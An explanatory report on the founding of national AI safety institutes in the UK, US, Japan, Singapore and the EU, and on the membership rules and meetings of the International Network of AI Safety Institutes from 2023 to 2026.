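# National AI safety institute launches around the 2024 Seoul summit and San Francisco meeting

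## AI safety institutes before the Seoul summit, and what counts as a launch

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and writes guidance, usually without regulatory power. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan opened a third in February 2024. In May 2024 Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent (the Seoul statement) describing a future international network of such bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Canada launched an institute eight days before the meeting began, and Korea opened one six days after it ended.

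The dates may be so close together because governments faced a deadline for joining the Network, or because they wanted an institute to present at the meeting. Budgets and hiring at home may also have determined the dates, with the meeting having little to do with them. Telling these explanations apart requires defining what an institute is and which of several events counts as its "launch".

### What the institutes do

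*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical offices inside government that focus on the safety of advanced AI systems and have no regulatory powers. It groups their work into research, standards and cooperation, with safety evaluations central to all three.

An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Testers at the British institute, for example, examined whether models could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out a series of steps on their own. They also tried "jailbreaks", attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Models do not pass or fail these evaluations. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not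 a regulator, will not label any system safe and will take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

Research, in this scheme, is mostly empirical work on what models can do and how to make them safer. For example, British staff have worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Under standards, the institutes write guidelines and protocols for industry, such as American draft guidance on how developers should set risk thresholds and prevent model theft. Cooperation covers agreements with companies, universities and other governments to exchange methods and findings. Evaluations contribute to all three, because a repeatable test is a research result, could serve as a benchmark for a standard, and gives two governments something to compare.

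The institutes depend on the companies whose systems they test. The British founding paper acknowledged that the work required access to the newest models, which companies had so far promised voluntarily. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts worry this closeness to companies might affect the institutes' impartiality. They also report complaints that the institutes duplicate the work of older standards bodies and neglect fairness and bias.

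Institutes that share the name also do very different amounts of work. Araujo and colleagues found that by October 2024 only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to adopt methods from abroad. A government could therefore have an institute for diplomatic purposes long before that institute could do its own technical research.

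### The first three foundings

Britain built its institute from an existing team. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, first announced the institute in the last week of October, according to the Jersey Evening Post article *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says*. He gave *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) at the Royal Society that week, on 26 October. The government officially launched the institute on 2 November, the second and last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with the press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The taskforce became the institute that day and kept its researchers and its chair, Ian Hogarth, but the search for a chief executive had yet to begin. Ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25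 funding every year to the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

At the same summit a day earlier, on 1 November, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo told delegates that her country would launch an institute too, Rappler reported. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) confirmed the date in a notice of 2 November. The promise followed an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed earlier that week. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) wrote in its press release, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, that it "will establish" the institute through NIST. One day later, the UK government listed a partnership with the US institute as already agreed, although the institute had no director and Congress had not yet voted it any money.

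At Bletchley, Japan's government only welcomed the British initiative. Seven weeks later, on 21 December 2023, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the government's AI Strategy Council that Britain and the United States had created AI safety institutes and that Japan needed one too. He aimed to set it up around January 2024, according to the minutes (Cabinet Office of Japan, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023). The institute opened on 14 February 2024, which was not close to any summit in the Bletchley series. The economy ministry's notice, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024), named Akiko Murakami as director and placed the institute within an existing agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The institute's own timeline gives the same opening date (Japan AI Safety Institute, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, 2024).

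By June 2024, people were using the term "Bletchley effect" for this spread of institutes from one government to the next (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

### The steps of a launch

Press coverage tends to give an institute one birthday. The American record shows how many different events can stand behind it.

Raimondo's speech was a pledge, meaning a public promise to create an institute, with or without money or a date. An institute then needs a legal home. A government can create a new body or office, or it can use designation, which means naming an existing body as the national institute. It is hard to say when the US institute began to exist legally. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, dated 7 February 2024, states that the institute "will be established" and, two sentences later, that it "was established".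 An Associated Press story in Newsday (2024) the same day described it as newly established and traced it to the executive order of the previous October.

Elizabeth Kelly, until then an economic adviser to Biden, was named director of the US institute on 7 February. This was the nearest thing the institute had to an official launch, meaning an announcement or ceremony that declares an institute to exist. Other writers have chosen different moments. *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), from the Office of Senator Todd Young, dates the announcement of the institute's creation to November 2023. *Why the NIST AISI Guidance on Managing Misuse Risk Could Benefit From Refinements*, a trade association comment by Abbate and Lekas, puts the launch in 2024.

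The institute's funding came later still, in the 2024 spending bill. Young and three other senators welcomed the $10 million on 7 March that year, and Biden signed the bill two days later, Ripon Advance reported. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* gives the amount as "up to $10 million". On 16 April, Raimondo named five senior staff, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, as head of AI safety (NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* has the full list). Araujo and colleagues counted only about a dozen staff in the whole institute that autumn.

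The U.S. AI Safety Institute first published work in May 2024 if a strategy counts, or in July if only technical guidance does. Raimondo released the institute's strategy on 21 May, the day the Seoul summit began, together with a plan to convene the world's institutes near San Francisco later that year (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). The first technical guidance was a draft, the institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) dates its release to 26 July, which was 268 days after Raimondo's speech at Bletchley.

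Two of these American steps, the pledge and the strategy, came on summit days. Each required little more than a document and a minister to present it. The director, the appropriation, the senior staff and the technical guidance all came on days without a summit.

The British and Japanese institutes went through the same steps in a different order:

| Step | United States | United Kingdom | Japan |
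|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 1 November 2023 | Late October 2023 | 21 December 2023 |
| Money | 9 March 2024 | April 2023, for the taskforce | Unclear |
| Legal home | Inside NIST; no clear date | 2 November 2023, by converting the taskforce | 14 February 2024, inside an existing agency |
| Head named | 7 February 2024 | Chair kept from the taskforce | 14 February 2024 |
| Official launch | 7 February 2024, at the nearest | 2 November 2023 | 14 February 2024 |
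| Staff | Senior team on 16 April 2024 | Research team kept from the taskforce | Head of secretariat in post by 29 February 2024 |
| First published work | Strategy in May 2024, draft guidance in July | Progress report in September 2023, as the taskforce | April 2024 |

Britain had money and researchers before it promised an institute, while the United States promised one four months before appropriating money for it. The Japanese institute's first published work was a comparison of Japanese and American guidance on AI, which officials had begun in January 2024, before the institute existed, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). Hiring has no clear end point, and the Japanese government was planning to double the institute's staff nearly two years after it opened, as Asia News Network reported in *Japanese government plans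 to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

The choice of starting date can change a comparison a good deal. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, dates the British institute's first progress report to 81 days after its founding. That count works only from 18 June 2023, one of the dates the paper lists for the taskforce's leadership, and the progress report came out eight weeks before the institute had its name. The paper also counts 74 days for the American institute to hire Christiano, starting from 2 February 2024, five days before NIST's own date for the director's appointment. Counting from Raimondo's pledge gives 167 days. The paper's date for Japan, 4 February, is ten days earlier than the official one. Errors of that size hardly matter in a survey of institutions, but they matter a great deal when the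 question is whether a launch came eight days before a meeting or six days after it.

### Deadline, target or readiness

A membership deadline is a date by which a government must have an institute or lose its place in the Network. Such a rule should appear in writing, whether as a condition in the Seoul statement or the Network's founding documents, in an invitation that names a date, or in a minister's explanation to parliament that the country has to act in time to join. Governments without institutes would also be missing from the list of members.

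There is some reason to doubt in advance that a deadline existed, since nobody had settled what counted as an institute. In October 2024, a month before the San Francisco meeting, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with comparable bodies, several of them under other names, and warned that the Network might struggle to set its membership criteria. But a government could have believed that it needed an institute to take part, even if no such condition existed. Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued in June 2024 that India's continued involvement in the international talks would be ensured if it had its own institute, but they cited no rule that required one. Evidence of that belief in a cabinet paper or a speech would support a weaker version of the deadline explanation, even if the Network's documents contained no such condition.

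An attendance target is a meeting that a government wants its institute to exist for, even though it could attend without one. One sign is a government linking its announcement to the meeting, as the U.S. Department of Commerce did when it noted that the American pledge at Bletchley coincided with Raimondo's presence at the summit. Other signs would be a director appointed just in time to travel, or a launch that obviously lacks something, such as staff or a work plan. Closeness in time is weaker evidence. The Bletchley, Seoul and San Francisco meetings were a little over six months apart, so a random date between the first and the last had roughly a one in ten chance of falling within eight days of one of them. A launch soon after a meeting counts against an attendance target, unless the record shows that the government had aimed for the meeting and missed.

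An institute is domestically ready when its budget, legal home, director, staff and work plan are in place. If readiness set the date, the launch should follow soon after the last of these was settled, regardless of the diplomatic calendar. The relevant records are budget votes, appointment notices, job advertisements and official explanations of delay. Of the first three institutes, Japan's fits this explanation best, because Kishida did not tie his target date to a meeting, missed it by at least two weeks, and opened the institute with a director and a host agency. But it was not fully ready. METI described the institute's duties as provisional, and the responsible ministries held their first joint meeting on 29 February, two weeks after the launch, as the minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024), show.

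More than one of these explanations can apply to the same institute, at different steps in its launch. The Bletchley summit set the date of Raimondo's speech, while the timing of the US institute's funding depended on Congress, which acted four months later.

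## The Seoul statement and the Network's rules on membership

The Seoul statement sets no deadline for joining the Network, nor do the American invitations to San Francisco or the terms that members agreed when they met. None of these documents requires a member to have an institute. They show how loosely the organisers defined a member and how late other governments learned the date of the meeting.

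### The Seoul texts

On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration, a political agreement whose annex is the Seoul statement. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The statement, available as the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), has three main clauses, and the second has five sub-clauses.

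In clause 1 the leaders affirm that international coordination on the science of AI safety is important. They mention institutes only in clause 2, where they commend the work to "create or expand" public or government-backed institutions, "including AI Safety Institutes", that help with safety research, testing or guidance. Because they only praise work already under way, a signatory that founded nothing would break no promise. Institutes are also just one example of the institutions covered, so a government could point to any public body that did research, testing or guidance. One of the three was enough, because the drafters joined them with "and/or".

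The sub-clauses concern cooperation. The leaders acknowledge the need for reliable and reproducible evidence (2.1) and intend to draw on shared assessments such as the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the research (2.2). They hope to make their technical methods compatible (2.3). Clause 2.4 lists steps that cooperation "may include": sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring safety incidents, exchanging or jointly writing evaluations, building shared technical resources, and strengthening one another's capacity for research and testing. The leaders also intend to set priorities, report progress and promote international standards (2.5). Nearly every verb expresses an intention, and the most sensitive items, such as information about models, are also qualified by "as appropriate".

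Clause 3 introduces the network as a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The leaders did not name the partners or set a deadline for creating the network. The clause does not make every signatory a member or require a partner to have an institute.

The Seoul negotiators set no target date for founding institutes, although other promises made in Seoul had one. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement on 22 May, saying they hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe AI risks ready before the next summit, in France. AI companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the same summit, scheduled for February 2025, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024).

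The Declaration comes slightly closer to a commitment than the annex does. In paragraph 4, which the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces, the leaders support the efforts "of the participants to this Declaration" to create or expand institutes. That ties the work to the signatories, whereas the annex refers only to "collective work". But the efforts are "existing and ongoing", so a government with no plans took on no new duty. The Declaration also accepts a wider range of bodies than the annex, including research programmes and "supervisory bodies", meaning regulators. The leaders wrote of "nurturing networks between these organizations", which left open whether there would be one network or several.

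The ministers' statement is similarly flexible. The signatories planned to share good practice and test data through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", wording that allowed countries without an institute to sign. Most of the 27 countries had none at the time, including Kenya, which had not signed the leaders' Declaration or the annex.

The Seoul statement did not oblige governments to open institutes, but some later accounts make it sound much firmer. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, for example, says that ten countries and the EU pledged in Seoul to establish AI safety institutes and an international network. Several of those governments did make or repeat such pledges around that time, but individually. A reader who took the statement for a joint pledge would naturally assume that the governments whose institutes opened in November were meeting an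 obligation.

### From "later this year" to 20 November

On the day the leaders signed the statement, the United States turned the ambition in clause 3 into a plan. Raimondo proposed bringing the institutes together near San Francisco "later this year" and promised that her department and the US institute would help launch a global scientific network. The release, which NIST posted in a shorter form that day, gives no month for the meeting but says the location was chosen because the US institute had recently opened an office there and wanted to recruit from the region.

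Raimondo's Commerce Department was already using the name "International Network of AI Safety Institutes", which does not appear in the leaders' text. But it did not limit the Network to institutes. According to its full release, the department planned to work with institutes and "other government-backed scientific offices" that focused on AI safety and were committed to international cooperation. Those two qualities are the closest thing to a membership standard in any of the early documents, and a government could meet both without creating a new body.

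Officials from Japan's Cabinet Office, two ministries and the Japanese institute travelled to Seoul and met separately with British, Canadian, American, German and EU counterparts. The Cabinet Office's trip report, *AISI 海外出張報告* (2024), gives a more precise date, October, for a meeting of experts from specialist AI bodies that the United States was planning. It also records that many countries in Seoul saw a need for a global network of safety organisations that would divide some of the work among themselves.

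The report also shows how one government prepared for the meeting. Japan had opened its institute in February, so its place at the meeting was not in doubt. But its officials were uneasy, because other delegations had kept asking what the institute would do next and they could not answer in detail while they were still setting it up. They concluded that Japan needed to settle its work programme with the October meeting and the Paris summit in mind, and to think about how to secure an international presence. This was in effect an attendance target, although the aim was to have work to present, since the institute already existed. The Cabinet Office minutes list the trip report among the papers for a joint meeting of the responsible ministries, which senior officials from the foreign, economy and defence ministries attended.

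A second Japanese document may refer to the same date. AISI Japan's *AISIの取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定* (2024) includes a plan to consider what the institute could produce in time for international meetings in October and January, but does not name the meetings. The document is a set of slides dated 21 October, a month before the San Francisco meeting, and reuses some material from June.

On 18 September, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had announced that the meeting would take place on 20 and 21 November (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*, 2024). They presented it as a way to start technical cooperation before the Paris summit. In an Associated Press interview that day, Raimondo called it the "first get-down-to-work meeting" after the summits in Britain and Korea. It would fall about two weeks after the US presidential election (Associated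 Press story on ABC News, *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*).

Neither the announcement nor the interview contains a reason for choosing November or a reference to an earlier plan for October. The election is an obvious possible reason, but no official cited it. October appears only in Japanese papers, so it may have been a provisional date that American officials mentioned in Seoul and never confirmed.

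Governments had known since May that a meeting was coming, but they had only 63 days' public notice of the date. Canada launched its institute 55 days after the September announcement, and Korea opened its own after 70. If the meeting had been in October, both launches would have come after it. A government that wanted an institute in time for San Francisco could have worked towards "later this year" from May onwards, or adjusted a ceremony once it knew the date in September. Nine weeks is enough time to arrange a launch event, but short for winning a budget, finding a legal home and recruiting a director.

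### The member list of September 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce's fuller version of the announcement (2024) names ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada was named as a member about eight weeks before it launched its institute, and Korea about ten weeks before. The department set no conditions on their membership and did not describe it as provisional.

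US officials had been even more generous to Canada in May. Their plan for the Network referred to existing collaborations with "the AI Safety Institutes of the UK, Japan, Canada, and Singapore", although the Canadian institute had only been promised and funded, and would not officially launch for another 175 days. They evidently did not require a country to have opened its institute before counting it as a partner.

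Membership did not depend on signing the Seoul statement or having a working institute. Germany and Italy had signed but were not on the September list of ten members, while Kenya was on the list without having signed. The department did not explain these differences. It wrote only that all members had "expressed a shared ambition" to advance the science of AI safety, which Germany and Italy had also done by signing. Adan and colleagues observed that the two countries would take part only through the EU's membership.

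The organisers expected technical experts at the meeting from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". That wording makes it very hard to argue that countries had to launch an institute by a deadline to qualify as members. A country without one could send experts from another office and still be a full initial member. But the invitation could still have put milder pressure on governments to launch one. The event had "AI Safety Institutes" in its title, and the invitation mentioned institutes first. A government that had publicly promised an institute might well have preferred to send its director rather than an official from an equivalent office. The American documents contain nothing on that preference, so any evidence would have to come from the government concerned.

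Press coverage may have added to the impression that an institute was expected. On 18 September, the Associated Press described a network of "newly formed national AI safety institutes" in all ten jurisdictions. TIME, reporting from San Francisco, counted institutes from nine nations, including Australia and Kenya. Neither country had said clearly by that autumn whether it would create one.

### Proposals for an entry rule

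Several think tanks published advice for the Network in the weeks before the meeting, and all treated membership as an open question. The most specific proposal was *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It discussed nine decisions that the members still had to make, including whether the Network should remain "a closed group of high-capacity countries" or admit any government that wished to join.

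Allen and Adamson favoured a wider membership, arguing that it would help countries to agree on the science, spread the cost of research, and bring in developing countries that might notice risks the existing members had missed. But they worried that a larger group would be slower, and that governments without technical staff would make cooperation harder while contributing little. They suggested that applicants should first demonstrate that they could contribute, for instance by showing "a minimum degree of expertise and capacity". Countries that fell short could cooperate through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD or the G20.

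CSIS's proposal for an entry test would make little sense if the Network already had one. The proposed test would have applied to prospective members, not the initial ten, and would have assessed capacity. A government with a strong national laboratory could have passed without an institute, while one that had opened an institute the week before, with a director and no researchers, could have failed.

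The CSIS report applied the same principle to leadership. It said the Network had no leader and worked by consensus or by members opting in to projects because the Seoul statement had established nothing else. It recommended that influence follow contributions of money, time and expertise, and predicted that this would favour the United States and the United Kingdom. Microsoft, which develops advanced AI and had signed a letter in October urging Congress to put the US institute on a statutory footing, funded the report. Its interest in the subject is a reason for caution about the recommendations, but has less bearing on the claim that the Network had no entry rule, because two other groups described the same gap.

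Adan and colleagues, in their commentary, stated outright that the Network had no formal procedures for deciding who was eligible or for making decisions. They thought it was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as an organisation in its own right. Their remedy was a membership in tiers:

| Proposed tier | Who would qualify | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent national body | Full vote, leadership of working groups, all shared resources |
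| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Working groups and some shared resources, but no vote |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | Particular working groups or projects, and selected resources |

This scheme would have given governments a reason to establish an institute or something like it, because their vote depended on having one. A country without one would still have had a place as an associate. The three authors warned that it might be wasteful for every country to found an institute just to join the Network, and suggested regional institutes as an alternative. Their warning concerned future members, and they gave no example of a government that had founded an institute for this reason.

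The third piece of advice, *Safer together*, came from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. *Safer together* called the San Francisco meeting the "ideal moment" to establish clear criteria and terms for membership. The Network had no office at the time to which a new institute could apply. *Safer together* recommended a secretariat to manage admissions and draft terms of reference. The secretariat could rotate among members, stay in one country, or sit inside an intergovernmental body such as the UN or the OECD.

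The word "deadlines" does appear in the CSIS report, in a passage that someone could easily misread. Allen and Adamson wrote that San Francisco and the Paris summit offered "some initial deadlines" for the Network, but they meant deadlines for its joint products, such as a statement of goals and a research agenda. (They also put the meeting a day late, on 21 and 22 November.)

### What the members agreed in San Francisco

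The members had agreed on most of the outcomes before they arrived. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from the first morning of the meeting, announced a mission statement, new research money, the findings of a joint test and a shared approach to risk assessment. The US institute would be the Network's first chair. The two-day agenda still included governance, structure and the frequency of meetings.

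The mission statement is the closest the Network has to a founding charter. All ten members had agreed to it before the meeting, and they issued it on 21 November. Canada's industry ministry, ISED, published the full text in *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The statement identifies the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" from the ten jurisdictions. The members describe the Network as a forum for technical expertise and plan to cooperate on research, testing, guidance for interpreting test results, and including countries at all levels of development. Each plan has a qualification such as "as appropriate" or "in line with our mandates".

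The statement sets no procedure for admitting or removing members, no minimum staff or budget, and no required legal form. The think tanks had asked for membership criteria, but the members published none. They kept the formula the Americans had used since May, which accepted two kinds of body, one of them an institute.

Korea's position that week shows how little the formula required. The Korean institute opened seven days after the research package was announced. By then, the Korean government had already agreed to a joint text about "our institutes and offices" and promised one of the largest sums in the package, to be spent through the institute's programme.

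The package was for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI systems generate. The members were particularly concerned about fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Governments and private funders made these commitments, in US dollars:

| Funder | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its foreign aid agency | $3.8 million | One fiscal year, for safe AI in partner countries, including some synthetic content research |
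| Australia, through its national science agency | $1.42 million | Every year |
| Korea, through its institute's programme | $7.2 million | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Support for scholarship |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million | Research on safeguards |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | For 2025 |

The official total of "more than $11 million" matches these figures only if a single year of Korean funding is counted, which gives $11.27 million. Counting all four years gives $16.67 million. The American contribution also covered work other than synthetic content, so the total for synthetic content, the advertised purpose, is uncertain.

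American, British and Singaporean experts led the joint test, the Network's first. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, on general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model makes claims that the text it was given does not support. The purpose was more to learn how institutes could test together than to rank the model. The testers found that small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently. Two institutes may therefore report different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake, which is a problem for a network that hopes to compare findings across borders. The members treated the exercise as a pilot for a larger one before the Paris summit.

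All three leading countries already had working institutes, so technical capacity affected who could run the Network's work, though it did not determine membership. Governments that were late, with a new institute or none, had a smaller part in the testing.

The members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, iterative and reproducible. They left the question of how to put these principles into practice to the discussions in San Francisco and later meetings. The United States also used the occasion to announce a domestic taskforce on AI and national security, which was not a Network project.

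### Membership since the first meeting

The United States was the Network's first chair, but TIME reported from San Francisco that Donald Trump's election victory had made the future of the US institute unclear. In February 2025 the new administration left the institute's staff out of its delegation to the Paris summit, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff*, and the institute no longer had a director. People familiar with the plans still expected the Network to have a presence in Paris. The United States remained a member and the chair despite losing an important part of its domestic readiness.

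The British and American governments both renamed their institutes in 2025, and in July the Network's directors prepared to meet in Canada for the first time since then. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*, reported speculation about where the group was heading. In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), the head of the Korean institute said that members had considered renaming the Network at the meeting, but some objected and the proposal failed. That outcome fits CSIS's earlier description of consensus as the default practice. The members also expected the United Kingdom to take over the leadership from the United States after November.

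In 2025 the Network did not drop members for having no institute or for missing a meeting. The Australian Department of Industry (2025) listed representatives from nine of the ten members at the meeting in Vancouver, Canada, all except Kenya. Australia, which had no institute, took part through the department itself. Four Australian research organisations and companies also contributed to the Network's third joint test, which concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

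In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain had become "Network Coordinator". The release lists the same ten members as before, including Kenya. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted in its headline that "safety" was gone. The new name also drops "institutes", which is more interesting for the question of membership.

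Britain continued as coordinator in 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the San Diego discussions, again listed the ten members. The institute expected them to meet next at the AI summit in India. The discussions had been about how to conduct and report evaluations. Participants agreed, for example, that evaluators should define an objective before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The institute did not report any discussion of admitting new members.

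In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed its first joint guidance, for independent organisations that evaluate AI systems. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) named the same ten members that the Americans had announced in September 2024. No government had joined in those 22 months, not even India, which had hosted a summit where the members planned to meet. No member had lost its seat for lacking an institute.

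## Singapore and the European Union: existing bodies given the role in May 2024

The Seoul statement covered any public body that worked on safety research, testing or guidance, so a government could take part by giving an existing organisation a new role. Singapore did so on 22 May 2024, the second day of the summit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave a similar role to its AI Office. The office's safety unit then had no head for more than 18 months.

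### Singapore's Digital Trust Centre

Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre for the role. Communications minister Josephine Teo had launched it at a technology conference on 1 June 2022. The centre is based at Nanyang Technological University and began with S$50 million from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital and media industries. The Edge Markets had reported a five-year commitment of the same size in its coverage of the previous year's conference.

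IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) lists the centre's original tasks: researching "trust technologies", helping companies turn that research into products, providing a test environment for data sharing, and training 100 researchers. The technologies included privacy tools, such as ways to analyse data without exposing it, and methods for checking whether an AI system performs as expected. IMDA was already promoting AI Verify, a toolkit for companies to test their own systems. Singapore was therefore doing some of the work of a safety institute 17 months before Britain launched the first one.

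The university's one-sentence notice, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024), uses "designated" in the headline and "established" in the text. "Designated" is more accurate, because the changes that day were mainly to the centre's mandate.

According to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*, the centre's new duties were to address gaps in the science of AI safety, work with institutes abroad and provide scientific advice for Singapore's AI policy. It would research testing methods, the safe design and deployment of models, the risks of AI-generated content, and governance. The centre already did testing, so the international role was a bigger change. IMDA kept much of that role. It handles policy and relations with other governments, and works with the centre on the technical side, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*.

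IMDA's account of the designation does not mention new money, a new director or extra staff. The institute still lists its funding as the S$50 million grant that started on 1 October 2022. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations said the amount left from that grant was unknown. The Digital Trust Centre's research list also looks partly relabelled. A table in its *About us* gives the relevance of six projects to the institute, and describes one on verifiable computation as work to "enhance" large language models. The table has no start dates, so some of the projects may be new.

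On 21 May, the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* already listed Singapore among the countries that had launched institutes since Britain did, and the American plan for the Network also mentioned the Singaporean institute. The time difference may partly explain this, since Singapore is seven hours ahead of London in May and twelve ahead of Washington. Still, Singapore had probably told both governments about its plans in advance.

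Neither IMDA nor the university gave a reason for the date. *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention an institute, although it shows that a Singaporean minister, Janil Puthucheary, was in Seoul that week. The most likely explanation is that Singapore wanted to have an institute in time for the summit. The designation fell on the day of the ministers' session, other governments seem to have known about it in advance, and no budget or appointment in the available record explains the timing.

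Outside observers disagreed about the significance of the designation. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues found too little information to say whether the centre had become comparable to the British, American and Japanese institutes. The Centre for Future Generations was more positive, noting that Singapore had already "red-teamed" an advanced model, or deliberately tried to make it misbehave. Later work supports the more positive view. Singapore helped to lead the Network's first joint test that November. According to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, by February 2025 it had also published a report with Japan on whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English, based on tests in ten languages.

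On 6 November 2024 Teo signed a cooperation agreement with Britain that covered the Singaporean and British institutes. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) gives the terms. Two weeks later, on the first day of the San Francisco meeting, her ministry signed another agreement with the European Commission. The Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) names the partners as Singapore's institute and the EU's AI Office.

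### The EU AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office to apply the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the office inside the Commission's department for digital policy and took effect on 21 February. The Commission said it moved quickly because EU lawmakers had reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023 and it wanted to start preparing before they formally adopted the text. It staffed the office largely with reassigned Commission officials and paid for it from an existing programme. The Centre for Future Generations put the initial budget at €46.5 million.

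The Commission announced the office's structure on 29 May, a week after the Seoul summit ended. Kroet (2024), in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, described it as a restructuring of an existing unit. Sioli, who was to lead the office, was already the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. The office was to have 140 staff, about 80 of whom the Commission had yet to recruit. Its five units, including one for AI safety, would start on 16 June. Sioli and others had expected approval to take longer.

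The EU announced the office a week after the summit, and the office already existed in law when the EU signed the Seoul statement, so the announcement is poor evidence of an attendance target. The AI Act's first compliance deadlines for companies were approaching, which better explains the timing.

The Centre for Future Generations, then called ICFG, argued that the AI Office "is not an AI Safety Institute". It said the Commission had designed the office for the AI Act and then gave it an institute's duties when the Network was announced, which the think tank called an "after-the-fact designation". It warned that the office might be badly suited to the work, because a regulator may find it harder to win AI companies' trust and because the office also has to promote AI adoption and innovation. Petropoulos and Reddel, both on the think tank's staff, later went further in *The EU AI Office needs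 top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They questioned whether one organisation should handle innovation, safety and regulation, and suggested that a new research body, a "CERN for AI", might take over some of the work.

The January decision supports only part of this argument. Four months before Seoul, the Commission had already told the office to develop methods for evaluating the most capable general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks and contribute to international cooperation. The United States was also already treating the office as a counterpart, in a dialogue on joint evaluation tools that CSIS dates to April 2024. The duties that came with the Network were therefore less new than the think tank suggested.

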